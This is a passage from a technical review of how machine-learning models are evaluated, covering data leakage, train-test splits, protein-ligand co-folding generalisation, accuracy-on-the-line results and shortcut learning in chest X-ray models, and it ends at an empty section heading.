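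### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

Work published in 2026 has narrowed the disagreement. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* applies a form of the calibrated scale to each perturbation separately, measuring how much of the range between the controls a simple baseline covers. Across nine datasets, the baselines nearly solved about 40% of the perturbations and left about 30% largely unexplained. On that 30%, scGPT and two other deep models did better than the baselines. The deep models recovered which genes respond and in which direction, but not by how much. An average over the whole test set hides this gain because the easy perturbations outnumber the hard ones.

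Other findings favour the simple methods. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) found that predictors built on foundation models scored in the same range as simple ones in four cell lines. Every predictor lost most of its accuracy on perturbations whose effects were unlike any in the training data, which are the cases where laboratories most need predictions. Predicting responses in a new cell line is also difficult. In *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026), the average response in three cell lines predicted the response in a fourth better, by Pearson delta, than any trained model. A linear model scored 0.515 and the best deep model 0.460. The best deep model was the team's own, which makes the result more credible, though Miller and colleagues distrust Pearson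 delta. In 59% of the test cases, the average alone reached a correlation of at least 0.7, so most of the response was common to the cell lines.

Some developers report clearer success. *SCALE* (2026) describes a deep model that reproduced the size of responses in different cell lines more accurately than two averages and a rival deep model. Valence Labs' *Grounding Perturbation Prediction in Biological Knowledge* reports that, for single perturbations, the accuracy of its model TxPert comes close to the agreement between two halves of the same experiment. TxPert draws on databases of known gene relationships. The training method also matters. *Needles in the Haystack* reports that several families of models improved when researchers trained them on one of the new weighted metrics. They also improved on metrics not used in training, so it is unlikely that they had merely adapted to a new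 way of scoring.

The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out" and recommends choosing metrics by the intended application. For a laboratory that wants a shortlist of genes to test, a ranking metric on the resistant perturbations is a reasonable choice, and deep models have shown a gain on it. The evidence that they can predict how strongly cells will respond is mixed and comes partly from the models' developers. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze would rather have models predict outcomes that matter in themselves, such as whether cells multiply or how strongly muscle cells contract, than look for a better way to score thousands of expression values.

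## Splitting the data so that the test cases are new

A model can beat both chance and the simple baselines without getting any better at unfamiliar cases. This happens when most test items resemble training items, so the average score mainly reflects how well the model handles familiar material. Whether the test items are new depends on how the team split its data into training and test sets.

### Leakage and near copies

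Leakage means that information about the test items, or near copies of them, reaches the model during training. The most obvious form is an item that appears in both the training and test sets. Other forms are easier to miss. If a team uses all its samples to choose the most informative genes before setting some aside for testing, the test labels have already influenced the model. An input can also indirectly reveal the answer. For example, a list of a patient's medicines can reveal the diagnosis to a model meant to detect high blood pressure.

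Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, collected reports of such errors affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They also re-examined studies in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars better than decades-old statistical methods. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the errors. By 2024 their list had grown to more than 600 papers in 30 fields.

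Near copies inflate a score even if no item appears twice. Suppose a dataset has ten images of each patient, and a random fifth of all the images go into the test set. The chance that the other nine images of a test image's patient are all in the test set too is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. So almost every test image has another image of the same patient in the training set, and the model can score well by recognising the patient.

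Protein datasets have a similar problem because proteins come in families that share an ancestor, and members of a family usually have similar shapes and functions. In an invented example, 80% of the test proteins have a relative in the training set.

| | Proteins with a relative in training (80%) | Proteins without one (20%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 40% | 80.0% |
| New model | 96% | 40% | 84.8% |

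All of the 4.8-point gain comes from the familiar proteins (0.8 × 6 = 4.8), so a laboratory that works on unfamiliar ones would gain nothing by switching. Total accuracy can also rise when neither group improves. If the developers retrain the old model on a larger archive that contains relatives of 90% of the test proteins, the total becomes 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85%.

Reporting the two groups separately would reveal this if the smaller group is large enough. In a test set of 1,000 proteins, only 200 would be unfamiliar. A score of 40% on 200 proteins has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, compared with 1.3 points for the score on all 1,000.

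### Five ways to divide the data

| Split | Method | Claim it can test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Assign items to training or testing by lot | Accuracy on more items of the same kind, from the same source | Almost none |
| By date | Train on items from before a cutoff, test on later ones | Accuracy on what the field produces next | The model misses the newest data |
| By source | Hold out whole hospitals, laboratories or instruments | Accuracy at a new site | Few sources, so few independent tests |
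| By group | Hold out every item from a patient, protein family or drug | Accuracy on a new patient, family or drug | Large groups take a lot of data with them |
| By measured similarity | Test on items below a similarity limit, or report results in bands | Accuracy at a stated distance from the training data | Few items at the far end; results depend on the measure |

A random split is suitable for testing some claims. For example, a company that wants to fill in missing measurements for compounds and proteins it already studies can hold out random measurements, because the cases it cares about will also be closely related to cases in the training data.

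Splitting by date imitates how people use a model, since they train it on past data and apply it to new data. But new items are often similar to old ones. Walters points out in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* that crystallographers often deposit structures that closely resemble earlier ones. He found eight structures in PoseBusters, a widely used test set for drug-binding predictions, that were nearly identical to structures deposited before 2021.

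A split by source can expose a shortcut such as the scanner mark, or a drop in performance like the one Boumeshed and colleagues found in their eye-disease model. But with only one or two outside sources, a team can't tell whether a drop is typical. A group split with few groups has the same problem. For example, several of the cancer datasets that Svatko and colleagues used had just two patients each.

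Cross-validation lets a team split the data by group and still test on every item once. The team divides the groups into, for example, five sets, holds out each set in turn, and trains a new model on the other four. However, the result then describes five slightly different models. The team has to make all choices about inputs and settings within the training part of each round, or information about the test groups will leak into training.

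The right split depends on what will be unfamiliar when people use the model. If chemists will apply it to new compounds for a well-studied protein, the team should hold out compounds but keep the protein in the training data. If they will apply it to a newly discovered protein, the team should hold out a whole protein family, because holding out compounds alone would make the test too easy. Kopko, Graber and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks*, built splits that imitate protein targets with few known structures and binding measurements, and concluded that the usual benchmarks do not reflect how hard such targets are. A split can also be too severe. For a laboratory that will work only on one family, holding out that whole family would understate how useful the model is.

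### Binding strength and protein families

Drug designers want to predict how strongly a small molecule, called a ligand, will bind to a protein. Co-folding models predict the joint three-dimensional structure of a protein and its ligand, and some also predict binding strength. *MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) examines how much of the ability to predict binding strength depends on familiar protein families. It uses 18,759 protein-ligand pairs with measured binding strengths, grouped into 2,203 families by clustering the proteins at 30% sequence identity. Seven of the families supply about a fifth of the data.

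Across all families, the correlation between predicted and measured binding strength was 0.588 for the co-folding model Nesso-1 and 0.467 for Boltz-2. A predictor that uses only the average strength for the protein's family reached 0.564 under random splitting. Such a predictor can't distinguish between two ligands that bind the same protein, though chemists often need to know which binds more tightly. The team ran the co-folding models on a smaller, balanced selection of the data, so the comparison is approximate. But a correlation near 0.6 on these data is still weak evidence that a model has learned how binding works.

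The team then trained random forests, a simple kind of model that averages many decision trees, on different parts of the input.

| Information given to the random forest | Correlation, random split | Correlation, whole families held out |
|---|---|---|
| Ligand only | 0.676 | 0.503 |
| Protein only (amino-acid composition) | 0.637 | 0.248 |
| Protein only (embedding from a protein language model) | 0.653 | 0.330 |
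| Ligand and protein | 0.740 | 0.456 |

The models without ligand input lost at least half of their correlation on new families. Adding the protein to the ligand raised the correlation from 0.676 to 0.740 under random splitting, but lowered it from 0.503 to 0.456 when whole families were new. A team that chose its inputs using a random split would therefore pick the worse model for a new family. For this reason, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues advise developers to hold out families throughout development, not only in the final test.

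They could not retrain the co-folding models or see all of their training data, so they counted each family's structures in a public database up to 2019 and used the count as a rough measure of how well the training data covered that family. The next table gives correlations within a fixed range of binding strengths, because well-studied families tend to cover a wider range, which alone would raise their correlations.

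| Public structures in the family | Nesso-1 | Boltz-2 | Random forest, family held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| 2–5 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| 6–20 | 0.38 | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| 21–80 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 81–300 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 301 or more | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.18 |

Both co-folding models do much better on well-studied families, while the random forest does not. On families with at most five structures, over the full range of strengths, the random forest scored 0.411 and Nesso-1 scored 0.324 (95% interval for the difference: 0.007 to 0.167). The Boltz-2 figures are less certain because the team ran out of computing time after 583 of the 3,360 planned predictions.

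When the team kept only proteins whose exact sequence appeared once in the data, the gap for Nesso-1 between the most and least familiar families was 0.49, about the same as before, so the gap probably isn't explained by the same few proteins recurring with different ligands. The pattern also remained after the team adjusted for ligand similarity, protein length and publication year. It does not prove memorisation, since popular families may be easier for reasons the team did not measure.

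A related test supports this caution. The team used several programs to place ligands in 50 proteins from the most familiar families and 50 that were each the only member of their family. The docking program smina, which uses a fixed scoring formula, succeeded on 86% of the familiar proteins and 62% of the others, so the two sets were not equally difficult. Boltz-2 succeeded on 66% of the familiar proteins and 2% of the unfamiliar ones when it had only each protein's own sequence. When the team also supplied related sequences from other organisms, its success rate rose to 46% on the unfamiliar proteins and stayed at 66% on the familiar ones. Much of its failure on unfamiliar proteins therefore came from a missing input that users can supply.

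Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues also tested 643 compounds against an enterovirus protein whose family had only two earlier public structures. The compounds were newer than every training cutoff the models' developers have disclosed. Ranking them by molecular weight alone gave a rank correlation of 0.469 with measured strength, compared with 0.486 for Nesso-1 and 0.395 for Boltz-2. This is only one protein, but the result is what we would expect from the family counts.

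### Ligand positions by similarity to the training set

The position and shape a ligand takes in a protein's pocket is called its pose. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested pose prediction with a benchmark named Runs N' Poses. It contains 2,600 protein–ligand structures published after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff of the four models they compared: AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. That makes it a date split. The team, based at the University of Basel and the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, then measured how closely each test structure resembled its nearest counterpart in the training data:

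$$\text{similarity} = \text{pocket coverage} \times \text{SuCOS}$$

Pocket coverage is the percentage of the test pocket's amino acids that line up with the pocket in the training structure. SuCOS measures, from 0 to 1, how far the two ligands overlap in volume and in the placement of their chemical features. If 90% of a pocket lines up and the ligands overlap by 0.6, the similarity is 90 × 0.6 = 54. The similarity is low for a familiar ligand in an unfamiliar pocket and for an unfamiliar pose in a familiar pocket.

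A prediction counted as a success if the root-mean-square distance between the ligand's predicted and measured atom positions was within 2 ångströms and the contacts between ligand and protein scored above 0.8 out of 1. All four models succeeded less often as similarity fell. Walters describes the decline as almost linear and notes that below 80% similarity, the models' success rates are clearly lower than the 80% to 90% that most co-folding studies report.

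In *Co-Folding with a Soup of Representations*, Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026) give figures for the 90 ligands in the least similar band, from 0 to 20. They also tested the same models on FoldBench, a general benchmark, with the same two success criteria.

| Model | FoldBench, 526 protein–ligand interfaces | Runs N' Poses, similarity 0–20 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 61.2% | 28.9% |
| ESMFold2 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
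| Protenix | 62.7% | 21.1% |
| OpenDDE | 55.3% | 15.6% |

ESMFold2 and Protenix both beat AlphaFold 3 on the general benchmark, but neither beat it on the least familiar ligands. With 90 ligands, a success rate of 29% has a standard deviation of almost five percentage points, so only the larger differences in the last column are meaningful.

Isomorphic Labs (2026), the drug-design company that developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, announced that its newer IsoDDE system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy in this band. Clinical Laboratory International, a trade magazine, gives the figures as 50% for IsoDDE and 23.3% for AlphaFold 3. Jang and colleagues, however, measured 28.9% for AlphaFold 3. Results in so small a band depend on which ligands and runs a team counts.

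The cases least similar to the training data might also be chemically harder. To check, Škrinjar and colleagues gave a conventional docking program the correct protein shape and pocket and used it to put each ligand back. It did about equally well in every similarity band, so the unfamiliar cases were not harder in that respect. They also built a baseline that copies the ligand's position from the most similar training structure and makes small adjustments. This baseline came close to AlphaFold 3 in the high-similarity bands, particularly when they judged success by atom positions alone. This is strong evidence that high scores in those bands require little more than recall.

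Many of the successes in the low-similarity bands involved common molecules, such as cofactors (helper molecules that many enzymes use) and relatives of amino acids, which appear in the training data with many different proteins. When the researchers removed ligands with 100 or more close analogues in the training data, the relationship between similarity and success became closer to linear. The models usually found the right pocket but had more difficulty placing an unfamiliar ligand within it.

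In the protein example, the retraining problem arose with Boltz-2, which has a training cutoff of June 2023 and learned from more than 25,000 additional database entries. These entries moved many test structures into higher similarity bands, but Boltz-2 was not discernibly better than Boltz-1 at a given level of similarity. The later cutoff also reduced the usable test set from 2,600 structures to 1,028.

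Other teams have found the same dependence. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* reports that, on 41 structures chosen to differ from one another, the accuracy of every deep-learning method tested rose with similarity to the training data. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* studied short protein chains instead of small molecules. All the co-folding methods did much worse on complexes that did not duplicate their training data, while the docking program HADDOCK did better on them, partly because it did not have to predict how the protein changes shape on binding.

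*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports good results for new ligands of a familiar protein. The researchers predicted poses for hundreds of ligands of Mac1, a coronavirus enzyme with known structures, including ligands unlike those in the training data. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 placed the centres of 90% to 92% of the ligands within 2.5 ångströms of their measured positions, compared with 80% for a docking program. This criterion is looser than the one in Runs N' Poses, but the result is still good evidence that co-folding can help a laboratory test new compounds against Mac1. It provides little evidence about how well co-folding works on proteins from unfamiliar families.

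### Splits that are new in name only

A team can also make the opposite mistake of describing test cases as outside the range of the training data when they are well inside it. A good score then looks like generalisation beyond that range, though the model has only interpolated between training cases.

Three quarters of the ligands in Runs N' Poses scored above 50 for similarity, although every structure was newer than the training data. In the PoseBusters test set the share was 87%, which helps explain why models do so well on it. Developers often use a limit of 40% sequence identity to keep related proteins out of a test set, but Škrinjar and colleagues found that this limit misses many proteins with the same fold, pocket and way of binding. Proteins can keep the shape of a pocket long after the rest of their sequences have diverged.

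A stricter limit on protein similarity would still not control for the ligand. ATOM3D LBA, a standard benchmark for binding strength, keeps its training and test proteins below 30% sequence identity. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues found that molecular weight alone reached a correlation of 0.436 on it, which matched or beat many published models. IPBind, the best model they cite, reached 0.732, so it has learned something beyond molecular weight. A score close to 0.436 is not evidence that a model has learned how proteins and ligands fit together, even though the test proteins are new.

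Materials scientists often test out-of-distribution generalisation by holding out every material that contains a certain chemical element, or every crystal with a certain symmetry, and training on the rest. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2025) ran more than 700 such tests in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. Models, including simple ones built from decision trees, did well on most of them. The team found that most of the held-out materials lay in regions of the models' representations that the training data covered well. When an element is missing from the training set, chemically similar elements are often still present, so a model can use their compounds to predict the properties of the missing element's compounds.

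The tests with poor results mostly involved materials outside the region covered by the training data. On these tests, larger training sets or longer training helped little and sometimes made the results worse. An average over all 700 tests would have hidden this and suggested that more data improves generalisation to new chemistry.

A team can check its split by measuring the distance from each test item to the nearest training item and comparing it with the usual distance between nearest neighbours in the training set. If the two are about the same, the test cases are not new by that measure. The check is worth repeating with a second measure, since two proteins with different sequences may have nearly the same binding pocket.

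### Distance as a warning about individual predictions

The same distances can help a user decide which predictions to trust. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* examined this for perturbations that reduce a gene's activity. For each held-out perturbation, the team calculated the cosine distance from its measured response to the nearest response in the training data. Cosine distance is 0 when two responses have the same pattern across genes and 1 when the patterns are unrelated.

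Three predictors built on foundation models had average correlations of 0.34 to 0.44 with the measured changes. On perturbations more than 0.5 from any training response, the averages were 0.07 to 0.14, while always predicting the average training response scored 0.07. Accuracy fell with distance, with rank correlations between −0.73 and −0.92 across the three predictors and four cell lines. All three models accurately predicted the effect of reducing RPL6, a gene that helps to build ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins. Reducing other ribosomal genes has similar effects. The models did poorly on SNAPC5, whose effect resembled no response in the training data.

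The measured response is not available before the experiment, so the team also tried the distance from the *predicted* response to the nearest training response. This worked almost as well, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 in absolute value, compared with 0.88 for the measured response. The 10% of predictions with the smallest distances were about twice as accurate as the average. Part of this is probably because strong responses are easier to measure and predict, but the distance was still related to accuracy among predictions of similar size.

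The models had trained on every perturbation in three of the cell lines and some of those in the fourth, and the team tested them on the rest. A "held-out" gene was therefore new only to the fourth cell line. When the team removed whole families of genes from the training data for all four lines, the predicted distance became a less reliable warning of error for these genes, which were the least familiar and where users would need the warning most. Accuracy fell as distance grew in only nine of twelve combinations of model and cell line.

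In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) found that agreement among a model's repeated predictions was a better guide than similarity to whether a ligand pose was correct. They took 25 predictions for each structure from each of seven co-folding models and measured how closely the 25 agreed. They scored each measure by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen correct prediction above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing scores 0.5. Agreement scored 0.866 and the Runs N' Poses similarity 0.771, even though the similarity measure needs the experimentally determined pose and agreement doesn't. Among the tenth of cases with the closest agreement, 96% of the top predictions were correct, compared with 6% in the tenth with the least.

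In 367 cases, similarity to the training data was at least 80%, but none of the 25 predictions was correct. For another structure, similarity was only 4.6%, but every model got all 25 predictions right. Broster and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on patterns in the training data that the usual similarity measures do not capture. Agreement among a model's predictions can also mislead, because the model may give the same wrong answer 25 times.

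## Whether higher benchmark accuracy carries over to new settings

An input's distance from the training data can indicate that the model's prediction for it may be unreliable. To find out whether benchmark accuracy carries over more generally, researchers test many models on the benchmark and again in a new setting, then compare the results. Often the scores fall, but the models that scored higher on the benchmark still score higher in the new setting. That ranking is enough for a team that only has to choose between models, but a hospital that needs to know how many cases a model will miss also needs the score itself to stay about the same.

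### Rebuilt test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. Researchers had been tuning models on the original test images for almost a decade. The team gathered new photographs from the same sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and kept 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

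Every model scored lower on the new images. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the best CIFAR-10 model's from 98.4% to 95.5%. The models' ranking hardly changed.

Chance can't explain drops this large, because the margin of error on 10,000 images is about one point. The best CIFAR-10 network lost 2.9 points on the new images, and the weakest method lost 12.5. This is the opposite of what we would expect if developers had been fitting their models to the old test images, because the newest models should then have lost the most. On ImageNet, new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test went with slightly more than a point on the new one. Overuse of the old images could still have inflated every original score by the same amount, which this comparison can't detect.

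Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. They made three versions of the ImageNet test, all with correct labels, which differed in how often paid annotators picked each image as an example of its class. When annotators picked the images 93% of the time on average, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. At 85% they scored 3.2 points lower, and at 73% they scored 11.8 points lower. But annotators picked the original images only 71% of the time, so this measure does not fully account for the drop.

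### How to fit and read the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same regularity under larger shifts, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model as a point, with accuracy on held-out data from the training source on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the shifted data on the vertical axis.

Raw percentages tend to make such a plot bend, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The researchers therefore convert each accuracy with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which gives the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. Then they fit a straight line:

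$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{benchmark accuracy}) + v$$

On the rebuilt ImageNet test, for example, a line through only two of the models, PNASNet and AlexNet, closely predicts the accuracy of the others. The line has slope *u* = 0.94 and intercept *v* = −0.305.

| Method | Original test | Rebuilt test | Prediction from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | (used to draw the line) |
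| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 62.0% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | (used to draw the line) |
| Fisher vectors (older than deep networks) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 25.3% |

Accuracy on the benchmark and the new data would be equal along the diagonal, so the distance between the line and the diagonal is the loss that all the models share. A model well above the line does better on the new data than expected from its benchmark score. R² is the share of the variation between models, on the probit scale, that the line accounts for.

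| Training data | New setting | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs (models pretrained on ImageNet) | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs (models trained from scratch) | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

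On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line might appear. Suppose each classifier has a single level of skill, *s*, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If a classifier labels an image correctly with probability Φ(*s* − difficulty), its accuracy on the whole test is

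$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

A harder test has a higher μ, which lowers every classifier's accuracy but can't change their order. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It no longer holds if the classifiers rely on different cues, because a single number then can't describe each classifier.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In the Camelyon17 benchmark, models classify small patches of tissue by whether they contain breast cancer, and the new setting is a hospital that supplied no training slides. Models with 95% accuracy on held-out patches scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. This looks like underspecification, but differences between training seeds do not fully explain the spread, which remained when the researchers averaged each model over ten runs.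 The hospitals also stain and scan tissue differently.

The linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original and shifted test images was also weak when random noise was added to CIFAR-10 images (R² = 0.44). The fit improved to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the images. In Miller and colleagues' simplified theory, a linear relationship appears if the shift does not depend on what the models have learned. It can disappear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift. Shortcut failure resembles this second case because the cue that changes is the one the models use.

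### When the relation reverses

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes conditions under which models with higher benchmark accuracy have lower accuracy in new settings. The conditions are that some training labels are wrong, the model trains until it fits every label, including the wrong ones, and the data contain many inputs that are irrelevant to the task. The relevant inputs can't account for a wrong label, so the model fits it by giving weight to irrelevant ones that happen to distinguish that example.

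Small weights on irrelevant inputs can have little effect on benchmark accuracy but cause errors in new settings. Suppose a model adds up weighted inputs and reports disease if the total is positive. For one diseased scan, the genuine features contribute +0.8. The model also gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 200 irrelevant inputs, which vary independently around zero at the training hospital with a standard deviation of 1. Together they typically change the total by about 0.01 × √200 = 0.14, which is too little to change the result. At a new hospital with a different scanner, each of these inputs is 0.5 lower. This shifts the total by −200 × 0.01 × 0.5 = −1.0, to about −0.2, so the model classifies the scan as healthy.

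Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear classifiers. Their result requires that the weights on irrelevant inputs are not negligible, that the shift changes those inputs in a direction that opposes the weights on average, and that the model's weighted sums are small enough for this change to reverse its classifications. In their simulations, more training data raised accuracy on the original source but lowered it on the shifted data. A larger dataset with the same rate of labelling errors contains more wrong labels for the model to memorise.

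They also trained more than 400 networks on satellite images, arranged so that the geographic region was a shortcut to the label, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, those with higher accuracy on the original source had lower accuracy on the shifted test. The relation was positive without the label noise, even though the shortcut was still there, and positive but weaker for networks that had not fitted all the noisy labels. Because the noise is extreme, the experiment is better evidence that a reversal can happen than that it happens often. An experiment with coloured digits gave a similar result, with a positive relation when there was little label noise and a negative one when there was more.

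### What a strong line can hide

Researchers have designed many training methods to stop models from using shortcuts. But *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) notes that careful ordinary training can match or beat many of them on DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets for testing such methods. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, suggest that the problem is with the tests. Using a shortcut doesn't lower a model's accuracy if the shortcut still works in the new setting.

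The scanner example can make this precise. Take a family of models that follow the scanner mark on a share *w* of scans and the real sign of disease on the rest. Let *p* be the share of scans at the new hospital for which the mark gives the right answer. Then

$$\text{benchmark accuracy} = 0.75 + 0.15w, \qquad \text{new accuracy} = 0.75 + (p - 0.75)w$$

If *p* is 0.10, accuracy at the new hospital falls by 4.3 points for each point gained on the benchmark. If *p* is 0.80, it rises by a third of a point, although the whole gain comes from the shortcut. Results from this second hospital, plotted against benchmark accuracy, would give a rising line, and the models that rely most on the mark would score highest.

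A test can expose a shortcut only if the link between the cue and the label reverses or weakens enough in the new data. In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen and colleagues derive a condition of this kind and show that benchmarks with such a reversal don't have a strong positive correlation between models' accuracy on the original data and their accuracy on the new data. They conclude that a benchmark with a strong positive correlation is unsuitable for testing robustness to shortcuts, and they found such correlations in most of the leading benchmarks they examined.

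This is compatible with what Miller and colleagues found, because the two papers are about different shifts. *Rethinking GA2Ms* describes two kinds. In diversity shift, the new inputs are unlike the training inputs but the same rule still gives the right answer, as is mostly the case with new camera positions. In correlation shift, the relation between a misleading cue and the answer changes, as when a hospital uses its scanners differently. A benchmark gain is likely to carry over at least partly under diversity shift, but it can become a loss under correlation shift.

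Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *WOODS*, measured accuracy both in distribution and under shift on data recorded over time. In an artificial dataset, a low-frequency signal agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the shifted test, while a high-frequency signal agreed 75% of the time throughout. Models trained in the ordinary way scored 74.5% in distribution and 9.8% on the shifted test. The losses were smaller in real datasets. Accuracy at recognising sleep stages from brain recordings fell from 75.1% to 62.8% on new machines and from 72.5% to 67.3% on new age groups. The largest fall on real data was in recognising sign language from new signers, from 86.6% to 53.4%.

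A strong line can hide harmful reversals because it is based on total accuracy. If a better model gains 3 points on 90% of the new cases and loses 12 points on the other 10%, its total still rises by 1.5 points. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for subsets on which the line breaks down, and found them. Such a search can turn up unlucky subsets by chance, but the examples in these subsets had something recognisable in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The findings are a reason to doubt that strong lines are common because harmful reversals are rare. If reversals were rare, defenders of existing benchmarks could argue that the benchmarks are a fair sample of what models will meet in use, even if they are no good for studying shortcuts.

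One remedy is to look for events that changed how a cue relates to the answer. The current version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests a pandemic as an example. Another remedy is to train on a source where the cue's relation to the answer is reversed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that adding such a source in a test with coloured digits brought the worst score across sources much closer to the median.

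### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Medical imaging provides a real case of the scanner problem. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on scans from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out patients from those two sources and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

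The network's high internal score came partly from distinguishing the two hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the scans had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so ranking scans by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. This cue doesn't help when all the scans come from one hospital, and the network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai scans and 0.733 on NIH scans. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the scans from these two sites. One of its cues was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but it could also identify the hospital from most individual regions of an NIH image.

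To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was causing the problem, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Each set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the cases were split differently between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
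| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The five networks rank in exactly the opposite order on the Indiana data to their order on the internal tests. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the differences within the last column are uncertain. But the gap between internal and external AUC was statistically significant for all four unbalanced sets and absent for the balanced one.

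Among the networks trained on the data as collected, by contrast, those with higher internal AUCs also had higher AUCs in Indiana. Their internal AUCs were 0.750 for NIH alone, 0.802 for Mount Sinai alone and 0.931 for both together, and their AUCs in Indiana were 0.725, 0.756 and 0.815. The drops for the two networks trained on a single source were not statistically significant. An Indiana hospital choosing by internal AUC would have picked the network that performed best there, but would have greatly overestimated its performance. That network also had the most training data, which may have helped it despite the shortcut.

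DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found a similar problem in networks for detecting COVID-19, which relied partly on cues like text markers on the X-rays and were less accurate at new hospitals. Performance can also drop within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, collected over a longer period. The drop that Boumeshed and colleagues (2026) found for diabetic eye disease suggests that newer models still have the problem.

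Medical models can also keep their ranking when their scores drop on new data. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* compared four networks on a public dataset from Guangzhou and on new data from a hospital in Hainan that used stricter diagnostic criteria. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases, fell by up to 0.19 on average, but the same network came first on both datasets.

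External tests can also miss a shortcut that exists at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show the tube. Sanmi Koyejo explains in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) that a model relying on the tube could miss the condition when there is no tube. Patients elsewhere have tubes too, so the model might do well at a second hospital and still fail in the emergency department, where patients arrive untreated. The test has to include untreated patients to catch this failure.

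### The "transferability crisis"

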